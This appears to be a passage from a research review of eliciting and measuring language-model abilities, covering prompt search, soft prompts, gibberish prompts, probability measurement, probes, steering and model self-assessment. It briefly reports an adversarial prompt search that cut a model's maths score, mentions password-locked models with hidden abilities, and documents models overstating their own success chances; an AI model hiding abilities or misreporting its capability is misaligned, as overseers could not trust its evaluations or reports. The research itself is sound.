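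The gains partly carried over to another model. Prompts that GEPA had tuned on Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial OpenAI model, from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts tuned directly on GPT-4.1 Mini raised it to 65.2.

A long prompt found by search can also supply part of the ability, as the French–English dictionary does in Greenblatt and colleagues' example. In one experiment, GPT-4o's programs for a specialised AMD chip used an average of 4 per cent of the chip's vector-processing capacity, and GEPA raised this to 31 per cent. But the feedback could include passages from technical manuals, and GEPA searched on the same tasks it was scored on, so the result, though impressive as engineering, is poor evidence of what GPT-4o could already do.

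The same search can also find prompts that lower a model's score. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to look for such an instruction while keeping the task intact. It added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76 to 10 per cent. Most of the replies ended with the words "final answer", copied from the formatting instruction, instead of the number. Because the model had misread that instruction, the drop is weak evidence about its mathematical ability.

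Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, even with a cap on the prompt's length, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof concerns the worst case, and ordinary tasks may be much easier.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The fourth step of the algorithm, the test on held-out questions, is easy to skip, but skipping it tends to inflate the reported accuracy. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 30 test questions, and each prompt gives the model a 50 per cent chance of answering any question correctly. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will score about 67 per cent on average. If the evaluator reports that figure, 17 points of it are selection bias, because the same prompt would score only about 50 per cent on fresh questions. With 300 questions, the best score would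 average about 55 per cent, so a larger test shrinks the bias but does not remove it.

The example treats every answer as a matter of chance. If the model always solved 15 of the questions and never solved the other 15, all 20 prompts would score 50 per cent and choosing the best one would introduce no bias. The bias comes from questions whose result changes with the wording, and brittleness measures this variation. At a brittleness of 0.5, roughly the level that Romanou and colleagues found in most open models, the best of the 20 prompts would average about 62 per cent.

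A variant of GEPA that recombines parts of different prompts scored 28.2 per cent on the held-out test for IFBench with Qwen3 8B, well below the starting prompt's 36.9 per cent. The starting prompt was in the pool all along, so the winning prompt must have done at least as well on the selection set, and the drop appeared only in the held-out test.

Yu and colleagues worked out how many questions would make a held-out test unnecessary. Let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary, $L$ the maximum length of the prompt in tokens and $N$ the number of questions. They count a question as solved if the model gives the right answer a high enough probability. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of solved questions in the sample differs from the true share, for every possible prompt at once, by at most

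$$\frac{\sqrt{8L\ln V}+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

For 20-token prompts, a vocabulary of 50,000, a margin of ten points and 95 per cent confidence, this requires about 183,000 questions. For a single prompt fixed in advance, a standard bound requires about 185. A held-out set therefore needs far fewer questions than a development set large enough to rule out lucky prompts. Yu and colleagues also showed that the required number of questions does grow with prompt length, because a long enough prompt can fit the sample and fail almost everywhere else.

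### Soft prompts

The prompts described so far consist of tokens. Before its first layer, a model replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, and the rest of the computation uses only those numbers. A soft prompt is a sequence of such lists produced directly by training. The experimenter calculates how a small change to each number would affect the probability of the correct answers, adjusts the numbers accordingly, and repeats this many times while keeping the model's weights fixed. Words cannot be adjusted in such small steps, because there is no token a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". The finished lists usually do not correspond to any words.

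Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, measured how many more continuations a model can produce when prompted with a trained vector instead of a token. They prompted LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, with each of its 32,000 tokens and got 24,426 different continuations. When they varied a single trained vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations, and these were not all the possible ones.

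For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and answers one user token with one token of its own. There are $3^3 = 27$ possible rules for which reply follows which input, but a written prompt of one token can select at most three of them. Petrov and colleagues constructed a model in which one trained vector can select any of the 27. Prefix-tuning, which inserts trained vectors at every layer of the model, is more powerful still.

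Because these vectors are trained, they can carry information about the task that the model never had. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a control experiment on a copy of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model) with random weights. This copy contained no knowledge of language, yet with a trained prefix it scored far above chance, though barely better than always guessing the most common label. Training on the task data had apparently encoded that label in the prefix.

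Researchers can also steer a model without adding anything to its input. In *ELICIT*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts with 16 solved examples and stored the resulting internal activity. When a similar question arrived without examples, they added the stored activity to the model's own partway through the computation. With activity stored from maths tasks, the maths score of Mistral, a small open model, rose from 2.6 to 21.3 per cent.

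### Unreadable prompts that work

A prompt can consist of ordinary tokens and still make no sense to a person. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 normal instructions and searched for garbled strings with the same effect. For each instruction $p^*$, they collected 100 replies from Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot of that year, and looked for the string $p$ that made those replies most probable. They used the model's gradients to shortlist token swaps, then tried them and kept the best.

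They measured the difference between the two prompts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both make every reply equally likely:

$$d(p^*,p)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim P(\cdot\mid p^*)}\big[\log P(r\mid p^*)-\log P(r\mid p)\big]$$

For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. GPT-4, asked to guess the instruction from the replies, suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a divergence of 19.4. The comparison is biased towards the search, because GPT-4 made only one suggestion and a careful paraphrase would have kept the "two ways". Still, the search's string, which no person would write, matched the original more closely than a fluent sentence on the same subject.

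Some of the original words survive in the string, but the odd tokens mattered too. Melamed and colleagues tested this by replacing each of the first six tokens, one at a time, with a marker for an unknown token. The replacements generally disturbed the garbled prompts more than the normal ones.

The strings also worked on other models. GPT-4 gave the top rating to 75 of 100 replies from Google's Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. These models might have guessed the request from the surviving words, as many people could. Interest in using such strings instead of written instructions has since faded, because newer models follow ordinary language so well. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) calls the goal "somewhat obsolete" for this reason.

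Readable sentences are a tiny fraction of the inputs a model can accept. Even if 1,000 of the 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary made sense at each position in a sentence, only about one in $10^{34}$ strings of 20 tokens would be readable. Interviewing a model covers only this fraction. But Melamed and colleagues started from behaviour that a normal prompt had already produced and found unreadable strings that also produced it, so they did not show that such strings bring out abilities that sentences miss.

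### What prompting can and cannot do

Petrov and colleagues also asked what no prompt can do, however long the search. Their proof concerns attention, the part of a model that moves information between positions in the text. At each position $i$, an attention layer gives every position $j$ that it can draw on a weight $A_{ij}$. The weights add up to 1, and the output $t_i$ is a weighted average of information from those positions. If a one-vector prefix takes a share $a_i$ of the attention, the new weights and output are

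$$A'_{ij}=(1-a_i)\,A_{ij}, \qquad t'_i=a_i\,v+(1-a_i)\,t_i$$

where the vector $v$ depends on the prefix but not on the user's text. Suppose that "tomato" gives a weight of 0.6 to "salad" and 0.3 to "bowl". A prefix that takes half the attention reduces these to 0.3 and 0.15, but "salad" still gets twice as much as "bowl". The prefix can push the output in a fixed direction, but it cannot change which words the layer treats as most relevant to each other. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that determine $A_{ij}$.

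Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer model to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning, it sorted them in descending order with 85 per cent accuracy. After prefix-tuning for the same task, its accuracy was 0 per cent, because it kept attending to the smallest digits first.

A second model had learned four tasks, sorting digits in either order and adding one or two to every digit, but its input did not indicate which one to perform. A trained prefix made it perform the chosen task at least 90 per cent of the time. In a deeper model, a prefix combined two skills the model had already learned, sorting the digits and then adding one, with 93 per cent accuracy. On a new task that involved counting how often each digit occurred, the prefix reached only 1 per cent. A small weight update with the same number of adjustable parameters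 reached 92 per cent, so the prefix did not fail simply because it had too few parameters.

The proof is exact only for one attention layer whose input is otherwise unchanged, which for a written prompt means the first layer. The prefix changes the input to later layers, so it can change attention there, though less freely than fine-tuning can. The proof also covers written and soft prompts only when they come before the user's text. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits on prompting apply to large models. The 2023 abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called prompting methods "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, and the April 2024 revision changed "strictly" to "potentially".

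Later work explains some of that caution. Petrov and colleagues went on to show that a prefix can make a model with specially chosen weights approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another. Ordinary training may never produce such weights. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), the number of layers needed for this approximation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

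Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed the need for special weights. They proved that a suitable soft prompt can make a one-layer model with random, untrained weights approximate any reasonably smooth function. Each vector in the prompt stores a sample point $x_i$ and the function's value there, $y_i$. Attention then averages the stored values, giving the most weight to points near the new input $x$:

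$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}\,y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}}$$

Here $h$ sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. This is compatible with the limit on attention, because the answers are in the prompt and the model only has to look them up. It also means that success with a soft prompt cannot by itself show that the model already had the ability.

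Soft prompts do not remove all of a trained model's limits. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to adapt a model trained on flips of coins with every possible bias to a task with only two kinds of coin. A list of past flips can make such a model predict as if the bias is probably near one value, but not as if it must be one of two separate values. Soft prompts improved its predictions but could not make them optimal. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) similarly shows that no soft prompt can make one-layer models memorise certain small datasets.

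Yu and colleagues proved further limits for prompts made of real tokens. There are far more possible answers of 40 tokens than prompts of 20, so for any given question, most of those answers have no prompt that short that produces them. This limit is less serious than it sounds, because most of those answers are gibberish. Another theorem shows that if a prompt is long enough, the model gives much the same answer to different questions of equal length that end in the same token. The theorem does not give the prompt length at which this would happen in any real model.

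Petrov and colleagues suggest using prefix-tuning to test what a model has learned, because a model that still fails a task after prefix-tuning probably lacks one of the necessary skills. This is better evidence than a failure with natural-language prompts, since prefix-tuning does not depend on finding the right words. But training can also fail because it stops at a mediocre solution, and in a large model nobody knows in advance how well the best prefix would do.

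## Answers compared with probabilities and internal activity

Prompt search still scores a model on its replies to requests. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can measure them without making a request, a method called direct probability measurement. A model that has learned English grammar should give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", even if it cannot answer a question about the two sentences. An evaluator who can also see the activity inside the model can look for information that never reaches the output.

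### Two tests of the same grammar

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two ways of testing. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

$$P(w_1 \dots w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1\dots w_{i-1})$$

"Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" begin with the same two words, so the probability of "Every child" cancels when one sentence's probability is divided by the other's. Suppose that "has" is 40 times as likely as "have" after "Every child", and that "studied" is half as likely after "Every child has" as after "Every child have". The grammatical sentence is then 20 times as probable, so the model passes the item, which contains no question it could misread.

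The alternative is to show the model both sentences, numbered, and ask which is better English. Hu and Levy call this metalinguistic prompting, because it requires a judgement about language. They compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" instead of having the model write a reply, so the difference between the methods can't be due to poor grading or unlucky sampling.

They ran four experiments:

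| Experiment | Direct method | Question | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Word prediction | Probability of a sentence's actual last word | What word comes next? | 384 simple factual sentences, 222 news items |
| 2. Word comparison | Probabilities of two endings, as in "The archer released the arrow/interview" | Which of the two words is more likely? | 395 pairs |
| 3a. Sentence judgement | Probabilities of a good and a bad sentence | Is this a good sentence? (one at a time) | 735 pairs |
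| 3b. Sentence comparison | Same as 3a | Which sentence is better? | Same as 3a |

Each question came in three forms. Three of the six models were different sizes of Flan-T5, an open Google family, ranging from 80 million to 3 billion parameters. The other three were OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

The direct method nearly always produced the best results. One of the few exceptions was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted words best when the prompt was an instruction. The two methods also agreed less as the task became less like predicting the next word, and as the prompt put more text between the sentence and the answer.

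Experiment 3a puts the questions at a slight disadvantage. The direct method compares two sentences, while the question presents only one and leaves the standard for a good sentence up to the model. In experiment 3b, the question presented both sentences, and accuracy rose for every model that performed above chance. The direct method still did better overall, and 3b is clearer evidence of its advantage than 3a.

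These results show why a wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. To answer correctly, the model has to interpret the question, apply what it has learned to a quoted sentence and match the result to the right number. Suppose its probabilities favour the right sentence in 90 per cent of pairs, but it turns that preference into the matching number only 60 per cent of the time. It will answer 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58 per cent, of the questions correctly. An evaluator who saw only that score would think the model was close to guessing.

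Linguists had already drawn strong conclusions from such questions. In 2023, Roni Katzir asked ChatGPT to compare two sentences and argued that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. He also rejected the usual defence that errors can reflect limits on performance rather than a lack of competence. He argued that a person may correct a slip if given more time, but a language model computes the same probabilities however long anyone waits, so its mistakes are failures of competence.

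Hu and Levy reply that the distinction between competence and performance can apply to models too, with the probabilities of plain sentences as competence and the replies to prompts as performance. Where to draw that line is partly a matter of definition, since the probabilities and the replies are outputs of the same function. Katzir's argument about time is weak, because a model that writes out intermediate steps often does correct its errors.

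The experiments are limited because Hu and Levy put no solved examples in the prompts and tested models that are small and old by current standards.

### Demands that come with the test

Psychologists who study children face the same difficulty. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when somebody names it, long before they can say the word. A test that required speech would miss what they understand. Speech would be an auxiliary task demand, which is something a test requires that is not part of the ability being tested.

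Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such demands hurt weak models more than strong ones, as they hurt young children more than older ones. They tested four abilities, each in two ways:

| Ability | Lower-demand test | Higher-demand test |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning (patterns in grids of digits) | Pick the most probable of the listed answers | Write the answer |
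| Reflective reasoning (problems with a tempting wrong answer) | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers | Write the answer |
| Word prediction (last word of a short passage) | Read the word's probability | Read its probability after a question about what comes next |
| Grammar | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which is more grammatical |

In one of the reflective problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, although $3 is the tempting answer.

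The 13 models were base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For the three abilities scored as right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured the gap between the tests in log odds, where $a$ is the accuracy on each test:

$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{a_{\text{low}}}{1-a_{\text{low}}}-\log\frac{a_{\text{high}}}{1-a_{\text{high}}}$$

In log odds, the step from 50 to 60 per cent is 0.41 and the step from 90 to 95 per cent is 0.75. Using log odds largely avoids the problem that the gap in percentage points would shrink for strong models simply because both scores approach 100.

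The gap tended to shrink as models grew for all four abilities, and this effect was statistically significant for all but reflective reasoning. The effect was nearly absent on several tasks in Pythia, an older model family trained on much less text. Longer training had a similar effect to greater size. Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B, an open research model, at ten stages of its training on digit patterns and word prediction. Both abilities appeared earlier in training on the lower-demand tests.

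Guessing probably accounts for some of the gap between choosing an answer and writing one. A model guessing at random will choose the right one of two answers half the time but will almost never write it. On the reflective problems, the small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one but had a much stronger preference for answers that were neither, which looks more like chance than hidden reasoning. This problem doesn't affect the grammar test, where both versions offer two options, or the word-prediction test, which offers none.

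A low score on a demanding test is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability when the model is small than when it is large. An ability may also seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size when smaller models already had it but could not show it in their answers.

### Equal conditions for people and models

Comparing models with people raises a further problem, because the two may face different demands. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a study in which Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested people and models on clauses nested inside other clauses. In a sentence like "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the two nouns in between. People did better, but they had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences.

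Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 and put a few examples in each prompt to match the people's preparation. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been given. The examples may have taught the models something about nested clauses as well as shown them the task. But the people's practice may have done the same for them, so this objection does not justify the original comparison.

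Equal treatment is harder to define in a dispute over analogies. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on new analogy problems, some made of letters. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. In 2024, Lewis and Mitchell tested models on similar problems with a shuffled alphabet. If the alphabet begins P, G, T, A, K, R, D, W, then PGT becomes PGK, and AKR should become AKW. The models' scores fell, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy.

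Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models do badly unless they can run a program. A model could identify that the last letter moves two places and still fail to find the right letter. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to count. But people can look back at the printed alphabet, which makes counting easier for them.

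The main question is whether counting is part of the ability to solve analogies. Lewis and Mitchell are right that this ability should carry over to new material, and a new alphabet is a fair test of that. But their conclusion follows only if the models can count through the new alphabet. An evaluator can check this by asking separately which letter comes two places after R. A model that fails this question will probably fail the analogy too, however good it is at analogies. Letting it run a program to count positions seems reasonable, because the model still has to discover the rule.

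### What else changes a probability

Measuring probabilities directly avoids asking the model a question, but a sentence's probability depends on other things besides whether it is right, including its length. If each word in a text has a probability of about 0.1, a twelve-word text is about 100 times less probable than a ten-word one, regardless of meaning. Hu and Frank therefore averaged over tokens on the reflective problems, where "$10.00" and "$1.50" differ in length.

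Word frequency matters too. After "The archer released the", a rare but suitable word such as "quarrel", a crossbow bolt, could receive a lower probability than a common but odd one such as "book". One correction is to compare each word's probability in context with its probability without the context:

$$\log P(w\mid \text{context})-\log P(w)$$

This measures how much the context raises the word's chances. It can also overcorrect and favour rare words.

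Pairs of nearly identical sentences avoid most of these problems, which is largely why the method works well for grammar. A model might still prefer "has" because the word is common, so a good test includes sentences such as "All children have studied", where the same preference gives the wrong answer.

Knowledge of facts is harder to test by reading the probabilities a model gives to answers, because the right answer may have several names and the wrong ones may be shorter or more familiar. Asking the model whether an answer is correct can then work better, as it did in a 2025 experiment that also examined the models' internal activity.

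### Training a probe

A network can contain a good solution to a task while its output remains poor. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Nanda and colleagues (2022) on small networks that learned to add numbers as on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The networks developed a general method of addition, but memorised answers still interfered with it. Performance on new sums stayed poor until further training removed the memorised answers.

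Researchers worked out that network's method by taking apart its computation, which is much harder in a large model. A cheaper approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity. To train one that recognises correct answers, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Collect questions, each with a right answer and a wrong one.
2. Run each question and answer through the model and record the hidden state $h$, the list of numbers that one layer computes.
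3. Find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make the following probability high for right answers and low for wrong ones:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

4. Do this for every layer, keep the layer that works best on a development set, and test the probe on new questions.

The model's own weights stay the same throughout.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used such probes to look for facts that models have stored but do not state. They took about 1,700 test questions on four subjects: who married a person, who made a product, who wrote a book and which label released a musician's records. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added the true answer if it was missing and had another model mark every answer as right or wrong.

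The researchers paired right answers with wrong ones and defined knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. This let them compare four ways of scoring answers. Three used the model's output probabilities: the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability of the word "True" when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct. The fourth used the probe.

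The probe ranked the answers best for all three models and all four subjects. On average, it scored 40 per cent higher than the best output measure, which is the difference between ranking 50 per cent and 70 per cent of the pairs correctly. The gap was 57 per cent for Google's Gemma and 14 per cent for Meta's Llama.

Asking whether an answer was correct always worked better than the other two output measures. In Hu and Levy's experiments, by contrast, asking the model worked less well than measuring the probability of the text. The candidate answers here were names of all kinds, so differences in their length and wording probably explain much of the contrast.

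One question shows how the measures can disagree. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent and "Volvo" 1.2 per cent. It never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. When asked about correctness, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score of 0.98. The probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones, although "Volvo" scored only slightly higher than "BMW Group" (0.080 against 0.065). Adjusting for length made the ranking worse by moving "BMW Group" above "Volvo".

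For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never written a correct one. Under a stricter definition that also required the true answer to have a low output probability, the figure was 7.2 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, an answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 attempts has less than a 0.3 per cent chance of appearing in any single attempt, so more sampling would be a very inefficient way to recover these facts.

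Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, which gave 23.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 21.2 per cent for greedy sampling and 22.3 per cent for choosing the sampled answer with the highest output probability. The probe would have reached 32.0 per cent if the true answer had been added wherever it was missing. Most of that possible gain could not be achieved in practice, because adding the true answer requires already knowing it.

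### How far to trust a probe

A probe has its own training, so it may learn the task instead of detecting information the model already encodes. If a hidden state contains 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on 4,096 examples, even labels assigned by coin toss. High accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the model encodes the answers. Gekhman and colleagues tested their probes on separate facts, which rules out simple memorisation.

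A probe could still do well on a separate test set by using a shortcut that also works on new questions. It might learn that well-formed company names tend to be right, or that answers to which the model assigns high probability tend to be right. Gekhman and colleagues checked the second possibility by comparing the probe with the model's output probabilities, and the probe did better. They also note that a probe may detect uncertainty without any knowledge of the fact, because recognising that one answer is wrong does not require knowing the right one. That explanation is less likely when the probe ranks many answers to the same question, though it could still rank them well by detecting which answers generally look genuine.

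Luck is a bigger concern in the cases where the model never stated the answer. The 9 per cent of questions are about a sixth of those on which the model never succeeded. A random ranking would put the true answer first that often if each question had about five wrong candidates. Questions about obscure facts presumably produce many more wrong answers than that in 1,000 samples, but the Volvo question produced only four.

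The comparison with output measures was also uneven, because the probe was trained on about 2,000 questions and the output measures had no such training. This resembles the mismatch that Lampinen found between people and models. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as hidden only if an internal measure beats every possible output measure, but they tested only three. A better prompt, or one with solved examples, might have narrowed the gap.

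Even a reliable probe can find information that the model never uses. For instance, a hidden state may contain the length of an answer even though no later computation depends on it. Unused information is not a capability of the model, so "Volvo Buses" shows at most what the model and probe can do together. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the internal activity and see whether the output changes, as Davies, Jiang and Zhai did with BERT.

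### Steering and the word "thinks"

Activation steering is a simple way to make such a change. A researcher runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, averages the difference between their hidden states, and adds this difference to the model's activity on a new prompt:

$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{A}-h_i^{B}\right), \qquad h'=h+\lambda v$$

Here $h_i^{A}$ and $h_i^{B}$ are the hidden states for the two prompts in pair $i$. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the model towards prompts of type A, and a negative one towards type B.

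A recent use of steering involves the false-belief test, which psychologists designed to find out whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In one story, David leaves the wine in the garage and goes out. Marta moves it to the fridge. When David returns, he should look for the wine in the garage. In the true-belief version, David watches her move the wine, so he should look in the fridge.

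In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 open models 192 versions of such stories. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two places as the next word after either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The best model was right 74.5 per cent of the time, and people were right 82.7 per cent of the time.

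Trott and colleagues also tried questions on the 21 models in their sample that had been trained to follow instructions. Average accuracy was slightly higher with a question (62 per cent) than without one (59.4 per cent), but the best models did not improve. The question also came in the chat format that these models had seen in post-training, and the answer still began with "David thinks the wine is in the". Questions therefore don't always reduce accuracy, but this task demanded much less of the models than judging grammar by number.

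Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, used the same stories with 17 open models. They took care to measure whole words, since the probability of "cup" would otherwise include cases that continue as "cupboard". The choice between "thinks" and "goes to get" still had a large effect. These are the percentages correct for the base model OLMo 2 13B:

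| Story | "goes to get" | "thinks" |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 54.2 | 93.8 |
| True belief | 89.6 | 18.8 |
| Average | 71.9 | 56.3 |

An evaluator who used only false-belief stories and the word "thinks" would conclude that the model had nearly mastered the test. When tested on both kinds of story with that wording, the model does little better than chance. Reading probabilities removes the need to ask a question, but the evaluator still has to choose how to word the text before the measured word.

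A plausible explanation is that people tend to write "David thinks" when David may be wrong, and "David knows" when he is right. A model trained on such text may learn to expect a mistaken belief after "thinks". Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people, and its size was near the middle of the range for the models.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then steered OLMo 2 7B Instruct with a vector, the average difference between the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions. To keep information about the test story out of the vector, they built it each time from only the other 11 basic scenarios. Steering worked best in layers 10 to 12. When the prompt used "goes to get", adding the vector raised accuracy on false-belief stories and lowered it on true-belief stories. Subtracting it had the opposite effects.

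The steering result is good evidence that the direction affects the model's answers, which a probe alone could not show. But the vector pushed the model towards a mistaken belief whether or not the story called for one, so the result is poor evidence of a hidden ability to follow beliefs. A researcher who steered only the false-belief stories could easily have reported an ability that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. Password-locked models allow a stricter test of steering because researchers know in advance what ability is hidden.

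### Reasoning models

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions weakened the effect of the word "thinks", while training them to reason strengthened it. Reasoning models did worse on false-belief stories that lacked the word than the general benefit of their training would suggest, and also lost accuracy on true-belief stories.

This does not show that reasoning makes models worse at following beliefs. The researchers measured the probability of the place directly after the story, so the models could not write out their reasoning first. The reasoning group was also small, with models from only two families, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3.

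A reasoning model does part of its work in the steps it writes, so a probability taken before those steps may miss much of its ability. Millière and Rathkopf give an example from Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat an internal computation before it produces a word. It had to complete a sentence about somebody who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because something was too big. With the same prompt and weights, the model gave "jars" the higher probability after few repetitions, but gave the right answer, "glow sticks", the higher probability after more.

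For such models, a written answer may measure the ability better than the immediate probability, which may understate it. An evaluator could let the model reason and then read the probabilities of the possible answers. But the model would be reasoning about a question, which it might misread, so direct measurement would lose its main advantage.

None of these studies repeated Hu and Levy's comparison on reasoning models, and companies increasingly withhold the probabilities it requires. The closest recent evidence uses only the models' answers to questions. *CogBattery* (2026) gave a set of psychological tests, including false-belief stories, to 54 models and to people. The models answered 77.2 per cent of the false-belief items correctly and people 98.3 per cent. Depending on the presentation, the models' accuracy on the main belief questions ranged from 77.8 to 87.7 per cent, and the number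 of models that answered all 14 correctly ranged from 16 to 34. All but three of the models answered directly, so these figures do not show how much written reasoning would reduce the effect of presentation.

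## Asking a model about its own abilities and urging it to try

An evaluator can ask a model whether it could do a task. Reliable answers would save much of the work of testing, especially where a real test is slow or dangerous. An evaluator who suspects that a model is performing below its ability can also urge it to try harder by offering it money or giving it an order.

### Predicted and actual success

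Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python problems. They asked each model how likely it was to solve a problem in one attempt, and warned that a later failure would have very serious consequences. Each model attempted the problems in a separate run.

Overconfidence is the average prediction minus the actual success rate. If $\hat p_i$ is the predicted chance of success on task $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

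$$\text{overconfidence}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat p_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$$

A model can be overconfident and still tend to predict higher chances of success on the tasks it solves than on those it fails. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Random predictions score 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a model predicts its chances of solving four tasks as 95, 90, 85 and 80 per cent, then solves only the first and third. Its average prediction is 87.5 per cent and its success rate is 50 per cent, so it is overconfident by 37.5 points. The success received the higher prediction in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75.

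Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident, although most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. The researchers switched off written reasoning so that the models could not solve a problem before predicting. The question did not mention this restriction, so some reasoning models may have predicted how they would do with reasoning, but that cannot explain why the other models were overconfident.

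In another experiment, the models chose whether to accept or decline each of nine programming contracts, offered one after another. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and half the tasks were too hard for any of the models. After some failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more, mainly because they declined more contracts. They hardly improved at telling which tasks they could do.

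The models' decisions were nearly always consistent with their stated chances of success. Barkan and colleagues take this as evidence that models reliably report their confidence. But each model wrote its estimate just before its decision, in the same reply, so it may have based the decision on the number it had just written.

On longer tasks, a model can revise its estimate as it works. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult software repairs. One copy of a model attempted each repair, and another copy, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success. The table gives average estimates in per cent.

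| Model | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | Finished repair | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 27 |

Kaddour and colleagues write that all their results show overconfidence, but Claude's estimate at 75 per cent was ten points too low. The falling estimates were little use as a warning, because they fell about as far on successful repairs as on failed ones. For finished repairs, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, close to guessing. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the grading, since an automated test can reject a sound repair.

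Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs by about the same amount, and a simple statistical correction worked better. But fitting that correction requires results from real attempts, which asking the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

Newer models also overestimate their own abilities. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success rates on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its rate by 13 and 15 points, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small one, by 38 and 41. Models' forecasts usually overstate what they can do, unlike badly worded prompts, which often make them look less able than they are.

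### Does a model know itself better than others do?

A model may judge difficult tasks poorly and still know some things about itself that outsiders don't. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel without observing your own behaviour.

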